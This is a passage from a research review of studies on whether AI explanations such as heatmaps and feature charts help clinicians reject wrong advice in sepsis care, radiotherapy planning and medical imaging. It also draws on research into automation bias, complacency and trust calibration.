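The highlighted features didn't protect clinicians from the wrong advice. Clinicians scored lower with highlights (0.262) than with wrong advice and no explanation (0.298), but the difference wasn't significant, so any added harm from the highlights could be due to chance. The clinicians were also exactly as confident as when they had no advice (3.67 out of 5), so a supervisor couldn't have found the bad decisions by asking who was unsure.

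The prescribing rules did best of the four against wrong advice, though again the difference could be chance. Two expert psychopharmacologists drew up the rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. Clinicians can check a rule against the patient, whereas a highlighted feature only shows that the AI used it. The equivalent for treatment planning might be to show which clinical limits apply to the patient and how close the plan comes to each.

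Clinicians scored low without the AI, so even experienced prescribers often disagreed with the expert panel, and correct advice hardly improved their scores. The researchers recruited participants through social media for a $20 gift card. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning followed the AI only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. But clinicians with more familiarity tended to score lower and be more confident, so scepticism towards the AI evidently wasn't enough to produce good choices.

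### Taking part of the advice

Doctors sometimes adapt an AI's advice, although many studies treat it as something they either accept or reject. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating sepsis patients with help from an AI. Twelve negotiated, for example by taking the fluid advice but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or delaying part of the treatment to see how the patient responded. Seven ignored the AI throughout, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were of their own view.

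The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom the AI's advice differed from what most doctors had done. Participants made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time, compared with 33% without any advice, whether they saw the advice as plain text, with a chart of influential features or with a ranking of alternatives. The feature chart barely affected their choices, although it raised the AI's usefulness rating by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and participants said that it made them more confident.

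Some clinicians used the feature chart to challenge the AI's recommendations. One saw that a low blood urea level had counted heavily, couldn't see why that would justify giving fluids, and rejected the advice. The chart couldn't have answered this objection because it showed only why the AI had grouped the patient with certain similar patients. The reason for giving that group fluids lay in a different part of the system. A planning heatmap similarly doesn't show whether the planned move will help.

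Eleven of the 24 also said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan. An oncologist who knows about a patient's earlier radiotherapy similarly has information that the agent doesn't.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which found that negotiation can make up for poor advice. The researchers first checked a real sepsis AI against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations had better estimated outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. This advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, where a doctor would most want help.

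The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand. Each physician saw one of three kinds of AI advice and handled one case without advice. A choice counted as optimal if the experts had given it the top rating for that case.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed it | Optimal choices they made |
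|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| None | n/a | 47.1% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further from the recommendation. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

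However, none of the three groups did significantly better than doctors without advice, and the doctors weren't good at telling good advice from bad. The share of doctors choosing exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8% when they could see the recommendation, and the rise was similar whether the advice was good or poor. Warnings could also do harm, as the share of doctors choosing good treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the AI wrongly advised against them.

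The less directive formats discouraged independent thinking, although the researchers had expected them to encourage it. They suggest that the extra options took up attention that the doctors could have given to the patient. Some participants also disliked seeing several conflicting options with similar confidence. A screen with three coloured curves for each planning step might have the same problem, although this study didn't test that kind of explanation.

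The prostate planner gives clinicians much less room to adjust a proposal, because each move has a fixed size. An interface that let them change a proposed multiplier for the rectum's weight from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, would make it easier to correct a move that goes in the right direction but too far.

### When the results contradict the AI

Someone reviewing the planner's moves would have an advantage over the doctors in these experiments, because the TPS recalculates the curves after each move. A reviewer who accepted a bad step could notice the result and reverse it. But two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) suggest that such feedback corrects people less than one would hope.

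In the first study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50.

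In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "sensitive" patients and rated its effectiveness for them at 68, when the correct rating was zero. This may be partly because they saw so few untreated patients. A physician who treats 78% of 30 patients sees only six or seven untreated ones, too few to reveal that they recover as often as treated ones.

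All these physicians knew about the disease came from the AI and the outcomes, so it was reasonable to start by deferring to the label. An experienced planner knows what a good rectum curve looks like, but would be just as short of contrary evidence. A clinician who accepts a move sees its effect and never sees what a different move would have done. If the agent habitually gives up a little rectum protection for target coverage, every plan can look acceptable, and the clinician won't see on the screen that a better one was available.

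### Dose advice in radiotherapy

One experiment has tested how radiation oncologists respond to AI advice about dose, though the advice was about the prescription rather than a planning step. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptive radiotherapy, in which the team changes the dose partway through treatment according to how the patient is responding. Clinicians looked at a past patient's scans, dose curves and other results, and chose the dose per session for the rest of the treatment. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their choice. Nine clinicians judged eight lung cancer patients, and eight judged nine liver cancer patients, for a total of 144 decisions.

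The clinicians changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver ones, usually towards the AI's dose. They tended to move further when the AI's dose was further from their own. Two clinicians never changed a lung decision. One wrote that major trials had found no benefit in raising the dose for lung cancer, but was willing to change doses for liver patients. The other gave the AI the maximum trust rating for every lung patient but still ignored its advice.

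Besides the recommendation, the clinicians saw a graph of the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of causing complications at each possible dose. Oncologists can read this explanation easily, and the clinicians' comments show that they used it, sometimes overruling the AI's recommended dose to reduce the risk of complications.

The model behind the liver version of this graph had few failures to learn from, because treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the data. It therefore predicted a high chance of control for every patient at almost any dose. One clinician observed that the chance of control was nearly identical at each dose, suggested that the last two sessions could be left out, and cut the dose from 7 to 4 gray per session. The AI had recommended 4.2, and the standard dose was 10.

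There was no correct answer to compare this decision with, so nobody can say it was wrong. But a flat graph doesn't show whether the dose doesn't matter or the model has seen few failures. Of the 34 liver decisions that clinicians changed, 25 went towards a lower estimated risk of complications and a lower estimated chance of control. Niraula and colleagues interpret this as clinicians protecting the liver, which is plausible, since the graph showed complications rising steeply with dose. But clinicians might also have made these changes because the graph wrongly suggested that lower doses barely reduce the chance of control, in which case the explanation would have passed on the model's blind spot.

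The liver advice was also of doubtful quality. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared the tool's advice with past treatments that had turned out badly. By the researchers' own scoring, the advice would have improved 74% of the lung decisions but only 30% of the liver ones.

After seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians agreed with one another somewhat more. This is good if the advice is good, but shared bad advice would also increase agreement. In a clinic, that could weaken later checks, because a colleague who has seen the same recommendation is less likely to object. The experiment included no deliberate errors, so it didn't measure how often the clinicians would have caught one.

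### When a real patient is waiting

All of these participants knew that no patient would receive the treatment they chose. A study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), measured how much this can matter. Oncologists compared two prostate radiation plans for each patient, one from a machine-learning system and one from a human planner, and chose one. In the simulated phase, the 50 patients had already been treated. In the other phase, another 50 patients were about to start treatment, and each received the plan the oncologist chose.

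The oncologists chose the machine's plan over the human's 83% of the time in the simulation, but 61% of the time when the plan would be used on the patient. They still found most of the machine's plans clinically acceptable, 92% in the simulation and 86% when the plan would be used.

The oncologists didn't know which plan came from the machine, according to UHN (2021), the hospital network that runs the centre. Unless they could guess, they must have been reacting to the plans themselves, not to the idea of handing patients over to a machine. Perhaps they looked harder at details, or fell back on the kind of plan they were used to. Some of the gap could also come from the two phases involving different patients, although the groups were similar. The hospital later used machine-generated plans for most of its prostate patients, after spending more than two years getting staff comfortable with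 the process.

Other centres have seen smaller drops in physicians' preference for AI plans between testing and clinical use. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a debate about whether automated planning should minimise human intervention, Harms notes that several prospective studies found drops of a few percentage points. He argues for keeping planners involved.

The Toronto result makes the 83% from the simulated ward harder to interpret. Doctors might stop more bad advice when a real patient is at risk, but they might also stop more good advice. The Toronto result supports only the general point that people choose differently when their choices have real consequences, because neither plan in a pair contained a deliberate error. The oncologists also saw two finished plans side by side, which makes a poor trade-off easier to notice than it would be for someone reviewing a single agent's steps with no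 second plan to compare.

Planners' edits in routine practice offer some evidence of what people fix in AI plans. Since 2019, Duke University has used an AI tool for whole-breast radiotherapy that sets the intensity of each small part of the beam. A human planner then adjusts the intensities before the physician approves the plan. *Understanding and Modeling Human Planners' Strategy in Human-automation Interaction in Treatment Planning* (Yang, 2023) trained a neural network on the adjustments from 526 patients' plans to predict planners' changes. Applying the predicted changes to the AI's plans reduced the volume of breast receiving more than 105% of the prescribed dose by about 25 cubic centimetres on average, while coverage of the target stayed about the same.

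Planners therefore improved the AI's plans consistently enough for a network to learn their changes, mainly by removing hot spots. Hot spots are among the easiest faults to see because the planning software displays them directly on the scan. Yang's data consist of the changes planners made, so any fault they overlooked remains in the approved plan and counts as correct.

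## What happens when clinicians are shown heatmaps on medical images?

Most clinicians in tests of AI heatmaps have seen them laid over medical images. The AI proposes a diagnosis for an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide, and colours mark the parts of the image that most influenced the diagnosis. The doctor can check whether the coloured area contains anything relevant, then accept or reject the diagnosis. Abrar and colleagues hope clinicians can check planning decisions in the same way.

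### Trust and safety in 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of an AI's output. In 37 of them, the explanations were heatmaps or similar displays of what had influenced the AI. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which produces a blurry heatmap from one of the last layers of an image-reading network. Six studies used integrated gradients, which also produced the planning heatmaps. The table shows how the reviewers classified the results for all kinds of explanation.

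| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually made clinicians trust the AI more, but the six safety studies found no consistent effect. These studies tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. The two studies with positive results changed how doctors worked with the AI, using similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the study with no effect, heatmaps didn't make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In the study with mixed results, explanations made six clinicians more confident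 in the AI's predictions, whether those were right or wrong.

The reviewers counted any rise in trust as positive, whether or not the AI deserved it, so the trust row is less reassuring than it looks. A dosimetrist who trusts a faulty planning agent more will presumably let more of its bad steps through. The decisions row is also limited, because some of its positive results combine the benefit of seeing the AI's answer with the benefit of seeing the explanation, and one can be much larger than the other.

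The studies are also small. Nearly two thirds had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. The 118 participants in the largest study had no medical expertise, so the review's total of 861 clinicians includes only about 743 actual clinicians. Around two in five studies only asked clinicians for their opinions or had a few specialists inspect the heatmaps, without measuring any decisions. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) found 371 studies that used explainable AI. Only 193 had validated the explanations in any way, and 45 reported building them into a decision-support system.

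### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more careful studies because it separates the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's answer. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, classified up to 25 MRI scans each as showing either glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma (a brain tumour), or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctor gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw a heatmap and gave a final answer.

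Average accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The last increase could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and the AI alone scored 88%. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list this study among the positive results for decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%.

The averages don't show what happened on the scans where a safeguard matters, but the paper's counts of agreement between doctors and AI make it possible to separate those scans from the rest.

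| | Doctor alone correct | Correct with the prediction | Correct with prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

When the AI was wrong, the doctors abandoned eight right answers after seeing its prediction. After seeing the heatmap, they corrected three answers but abandoned two more right ones, a net gain of one. The heatmap therefore helped them recover almost none of their lost accuracy, though a study of only 89 decisions could have missed a modest benefit.

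Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decision changes prompted by the heatmap were wrong. That is 4 changes out of 13, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%. After seeing only the prediction, doctors changed their answers 44 times, and 8 of those changes (18%) were wrong. The small number of changes after the heatmap appeared, fewer than 2% of 759 final decisions, is more informative than the percentage that were wrong.

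Jin and colleagues had picked the heatmap method from 16 candidates because it reflected the model's decisions most truthfully, so a careless choice of method doesn't explain the result. They attribute it to the heatmap's content, because the colours came with no reasons or descriptions of clinical features and so gave doctors little help in recognising a wrong prediction. The order of the study may also have contributed, since each doctor had already answered twice before seeing the heatmap.

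The doctors also rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In two examples from the paper, the heatmap for a wrong prediction averaged 6.65, above the overall mean of 6.1, while the heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.13. A doctor who used this match to decide whether to accept each prediction would have been wrong both times.

Two thirds of the doctors asked for a heatmap on fewer than 30% of the scans, including five who never asked for one. Doctors were more likely to ask when the AI disagreed with them. Focusing on disagreements is a sensible use of time, but it leaves out cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. This happened 39 times before the doctors had seen any prediction. A planner who opened the heatmap only for surprising moves would likewise miss unreasonable moves that seem normal.

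### Biased and wrong predictions

A heatmap should be most useful when the AI relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a normal model, and others came from models with a deliberate bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some participants also saw heatmaps.

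The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The smaller loss with heatmaps could be due to chance, and even if the difference were real, it would recover only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. This result deserves more weight than most of the others because the study was large and the fault was in how the biased models reached their decisions, which heatmaps are meant to show.

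Better attribution methods might not be enough to stop clinicians from relying on wrong AI suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) designed their explanations by hand, since the heatmaps that software produces may be too crude. As Ud Din and colleagues describe the study, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, some with wrong AI suggestions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details made the radiologists less reliant on the wrong suggestions.

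More detail can even make AI support less helpful. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI support for diagnosing breast cancer, starting with a plain suggestion, then adding confidence scores and later a map of the tumour's location. According to the review, the clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the plain suggestion and found them harder to understand, but their trust in the AI didn't change.

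The review reports that clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time "even on deliberately misclassified cases". In the original study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), the 86% is the average agreement over all cases, including those the AI got right. Ten doctors each judged ten COVID-19 patients, for whom an AI had predicted either admission to hospital or care at home. Five of the ten predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

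That is still a lot, especially as the doctors knew that some of the predictions were wrong. But several things could have inflated it. Each doctor saw the five correct predictions first, which may have made them trust the AI more. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of these patients seem to have been borderline. Without a group that saw no explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered agreement.

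Doctors with more years of experience tended to agree with the AI more often, and the two who had called themselves sceptical of AI agreed with it 90% of the time. These patterns are unreliable because the study had only ten participants, but they don't support the idea that experience or scepticism protects reviewers from accepting unreasonable AI decisions.

### Heatmaps in a working emergency department

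In the spring of 2020, two emergency departments in San Diego added AI heatmaps to chest X-rays to help doctors find pneumonia. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) surveyed doctors about 202 of the X-rays and asked whether the display had contributed to their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues cite this as the only real-time clinical deployment in which doctors did not change their diagnoses, but the study did not compare diagnoses with and without the heatmap.

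The doctors said yes for 41 of the 202 (20%). In 12 of these, the heatmap had contributed to the treatment plan, in 11 to the choice of tests and in 6 to the final diagnosis. Several doctors said it had shown them faint patches in the lungs that they had missed, and some ordered COVID-19 tests because of it. The survey can't show whether this influence was good, because nobody checked the decisions against the patients' true condition.

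This heatmap also differs from an attribution map. Its colours show the AI's estimate of how likely pneumonia is at each point of the X-ray, not how the AI reached that estimate. A doctor can check the estimate directly by looking at the lung underneath.

### What clinicians believe they understand

Clinicians often overestimate how well they understand AI displays. For *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians (ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists) about AI analyses of retinal scans, which can reveal eye damage from cancer drugs. Ud Din and colleagues report that understanding varied widely across the six types of output and that the clinicians often overestimated their own. Clinicians who misread a heatmap in a planning interface could therefore still rate it as clear on a questionnaire.

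More encouragingly, explanations led experienced clinicians in the same interviews to trust the AI less in complex cases where it was wrong. Less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. The clinicians were only describing their trust in an interview, so this doesn't prove that the experienced ones would have rejected the wrong output at work.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) tested an AI that helps pathologists score how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Their grading improved, but 8 of the 14 pathologists didn't think the AI had helped.

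### Where explanations helped

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported that some formats tired clinicians or made them rely too much on the AI, with some studies reporting both.

Many of the benefits come from experiments in which the AI was right. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases with correct advice, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects. In such a test, an explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will always improve their accuracy. The same explanation would reduce accuracy if the AI were always wrong, and neither test would show whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

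Whether markings help also depends on the doctor's expertise. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), doctors received advice on chest X-rays, with or without markings that showed what the advice was based on. According to *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), the markings made 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors more accurate, but not 106 radiologists. This is probably because radiologists already know where to look.

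The display also has to use concepts that clinicians already work with. The pathologists in the prostate study rated an overlay of the cancer's growth patterns as the most useful part of the AI's feedback. Pathologists use these patterns to grade the disease themselves, so they could compare each coloured area with the tissue beneath it.

Radiologists reading prostate MRI scans showed a similar preference. Ten rated attribution heatmaps low for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the colours were in the wrong places. In another study, seven radiologists used an interactive system that explained its findings in terms of familiar clinical features, and their understanding and lesion scoring improved. Ud Din and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

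### From an image to a dose curve

A heatmap on an X-ray shows the doctor where to look. The six neurosurgeons in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) expected the colours to fall on the features inside the tumour that distinguish one grade from another. A dose-volume histogram (DVH) doesn't show location. If the high-dose end of the rectum curve is red, the colour marks a range of doses, and the tissue receiving them could be anywhere in the organ.

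A DVH also gives clinicians much less to search than a medical image does. A faint patch in a lung is easy to overlook, but three curves fit on one screen, and ordinary software can list the limits that a plan breaks. A DVH heatmap would therefore rarely help clinicians notice something they had missed, which was the benefit the emergency doctors described. Colouring the dose on the CT slices would be closer to the pathologists' overlay, because an oncologist could see a hot spot against the rectal wall. It would show what is wrong with the plan, but it wouldn't explain why the agent chose its next move.

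Diagnoses and planning steps also differ in how clinicians can check them. Colour over healthy lung is a fairly good reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. Cutting the rectum's weight often helps a plan, even though red on the PTV next to that proposal may look just as wrong. However, a planner can run the move and see new curves within seconds or minutes, while the neurosurgeons never found out during the study whether a tumour was a glioblastoma.

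The COVID-19 study may be closer to treatment planning than the image studies. Its most popular explanation method, SHAP, showed how much each of a patient's measurements, such as age or a blood test result, pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. A DVH heatmap does much the same with points on a curve. Participants often agreed with wrong predictions, which suggests that this problem isn't limited to images, although the study can't show that the explanations caused it.

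Finally, clinicians in the image studies made one decision per patient. Researchers timed two of the COVID-19 doctors as they thought aloud, and the doctors spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP display. At that speed, looking at the colours for all 16 steps of the prostate plan would take about four and a half minutes, not counting time to judge whether the moves were sensible.

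## Why do people accept wrong advice even when it is explained?

Doctors in the imaging studies often kept the AI's wrong diagnosis even after a heatmap had shown them what it was based on. Psychologists have studied the same habit for decades in people who supervise autopilots and industrial plants, and newer experiments have found it in volunteers who judge beer reviews, apartment prices or job applications with an AI's help.

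### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

Supervisors can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing evidence against it, or through complacency, which means watching the machine too loosely to notice that something needs attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues say that automation bias shows up when the machine gives wrong advice, and complacency when it gives none although it should. They studied the first failure after a run of correct behaviour, when people have least reason to expect one.

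A planning agent can give wrong advice, such as proposing to cut the rectum's weight in a plan that already overdoses the rectum. It can also fail to give advice, for example if it reaches nine points and stops even though a hot spot lies against the rectal wall. The proposed interface explains the moves the agent makes, so in the second case the reviewer would have no heatmap to look at.

Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental evidence. Most clinics work like this. The radiation therapist who pointed out every faulty scan and then approved them all was distracted by something in the room. The machine's reliability and consistency also affect how people monitor it, according to Parasuraman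 and Riley's *Humans and Automation*. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article for patient-safety staff, cites 2007 research showing that people become less likely to question a machine once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time.

The prostate agent would pass that mark quickly. If a plan takes 14 steps and one step in 100 is unreasonable, the reviewer would meet a bad step about once in seven plans. The chance that the first 100 steps are all sound is better than one in three, and in that case the reviewer would have learned by then that studying the screen closely makes no difference to the outcome.

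### Skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983) described a further problem in industrial plants. Operators who mostly watch an automatic system must still take over when it fails, but watching doesn't exercise the physical skills this requires, so those skills deteriorate. She pointed to studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target.

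The least-trained prostate agent was clumsy in the same way, raising parameters and then lowering them again. A dosimetrist who has spent two years approving an agent's steps might well start to plan that way. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) quotes Bainbridge's best-known observation, that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If the agent handles the routine prostate cases, the dosimetrist gets the re-treatments and the plans the agent couldn't finish, and has less recent practice on ordinary ones.

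People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. A reviewer who steps in at step 12 has to work out why the nine parameters are set as they are before changing any of them. This is a fair argument for showing clinicians each step, with or without colours, because a reviewer who has followed steps 1 to 11 will know more about the plan than one who sees it only when it goes wrong, but only if they have been paying attention.

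### Trust that fits the case

People's trust in a machine is well calibrated if they rely on it about as much as its reliability warrants. This is hard with the planning agent because it does very well on standard prostate cases but could fail almost every time on men who need stricter limits. According to PSQH, trust follows a person's experience with the tool. A reviewer who has watched the agent succeed on 100 standard cases will tend to trust it as much with a man who needs stricter limits because he had pelvic radiotherapy ten years ago.

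*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers leave it on most of the time and override it when they see a snowy landscape. A clinician could similarly rely on a planning agent most of the time but closely check every re-treatment it proposes. In both examples, the person can tell from the situation when to be careful, without an explanation of the machine's reasoning.

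They also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody can apply that rule at the time, because whether the advice was right only becomes clear later. They prefer to call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would themselves. By this standard, a reviewer who accepts all of the agent's steps may be acting sensibly, even on steps that turn out to be wrong. To help, a heatmap would have to give the reviewer a reason to treat a particular step differently from the rest.

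Few studies in medicine show whether trust matches reliability. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those did so by asking people how much they trusted the AI.

### What an explanation does to the person reading it

If people treat an explanation as evidence about a particular answer, they should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. But they may instead take it as a sign that the AI is competent and accept more of both, or reading it may leave them less attention for the case itself. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these effects, so researchers have to include wrong advice in their experiments and report the results for those cases separately.

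*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, so that nobody could do especially well by copying it. Every AI recommendation came with a confidence score. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI or, for the logic questions, a written argument.

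On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time, or 88% with the highlights added. No explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks, and explanations written by a person did no better than the software's.

The flat average combines two opposite effects. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that most people wouldn't have made the AI's book review mistakes on their own, so participants saw it fail at easy items and became wary. If that is right, explanations mislead people least about errors they would have caught anyway, so the book review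 result offers little reassurance about clinicians reviewing subtle planning errors.

Only 17 of the 138 participants who mentioned the explanations when describing their approach said they had used them to test the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlighted words to read faster.

Experiments with explanations in ordinary language show much the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were best at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. Explanations made them rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy.

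*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, in the ordinary sense of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down. But the researchers warn that this doesn't mean people could tell good advice from bad, because explanations changed how often people followed the AI by about the same amount whether its advice was right or wrong.

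People's reliance on AI can become more appropriate overall even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept anything it recommends. Their decisions become 5 points more accurate on the 80% of cases where the AI is right and 5 points less accurate on the other 20%, a net gain of 3 points. For a planning agent with 99% sound steps, the net gain would be 4.9 points. In a trial that reported only this figure, the heatmap would look like a success, although reviewers had become 5 points worse at stopping bad steps.

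### Heatmaps on job applications

The closest non-medical test of the proposed interface involves hiring. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each read 16 two-page résumés, half of them from suitable candidates, and compared them with a list of criteria. Most participants also received advice on each résumé, and a quarter of that advice was wrong.

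In two experiments, some people saw the résumés with words shaded according to their importance to the AI. In another, some saw a bar for each criterion, green if the AI judged that the candidate met it fully and red if not. The table gives the share of correct decisions, with explained and unexplained advice combined.

| Experiment | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no explanations | 68% | 73% | 58% |
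| Human-resources employees, no explanations | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Students, heatmaps for some, 60 seconds per résumé | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| Students, heatmaps for some, no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Students, bars for some | 72% | 77% | 63% |

Wrong advice lowered people's performance by 9 to 12 percentage points, and in every experiment this loss was larger than the gain from right advice. The employees, who had about three years' experience on average, were no less affected than the students. People who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as people rated right advice, so they evidently hadn't noticed anything wrong.

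The explanations didn't significantly change any of this. Average scores were 0.7 to 1.7 points higher with them than without, a difference that could easily be chance. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, slightly above every group's average.

Cecil and colleagues conclude that heatmaps made people rely more on correct advice when they had unlimited time. The evidence for this is weak, because the test of whether heatmaps affected right and wrong advice differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and only 95 people in that experiment received advice. Even if the effect is real, the heatmaps only made people less likely to reject good advice and didn't help them reject bad advice.

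People who received wrong advice without an explanation were less confident in their decisions than people who had no advice, but those who also saw the bars were more confident than people who had no advice. The researchers suggest that the bars made errors easier to spot, so people felt surer about overruling the advice. But decisions after wrong advice were no more accurate with the bars, so the bars may just as well have removed a justified doubt.

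### Too much to look at

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone got the same predictions, but some also saw how much the formula added for each bathroom or square foot. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high.

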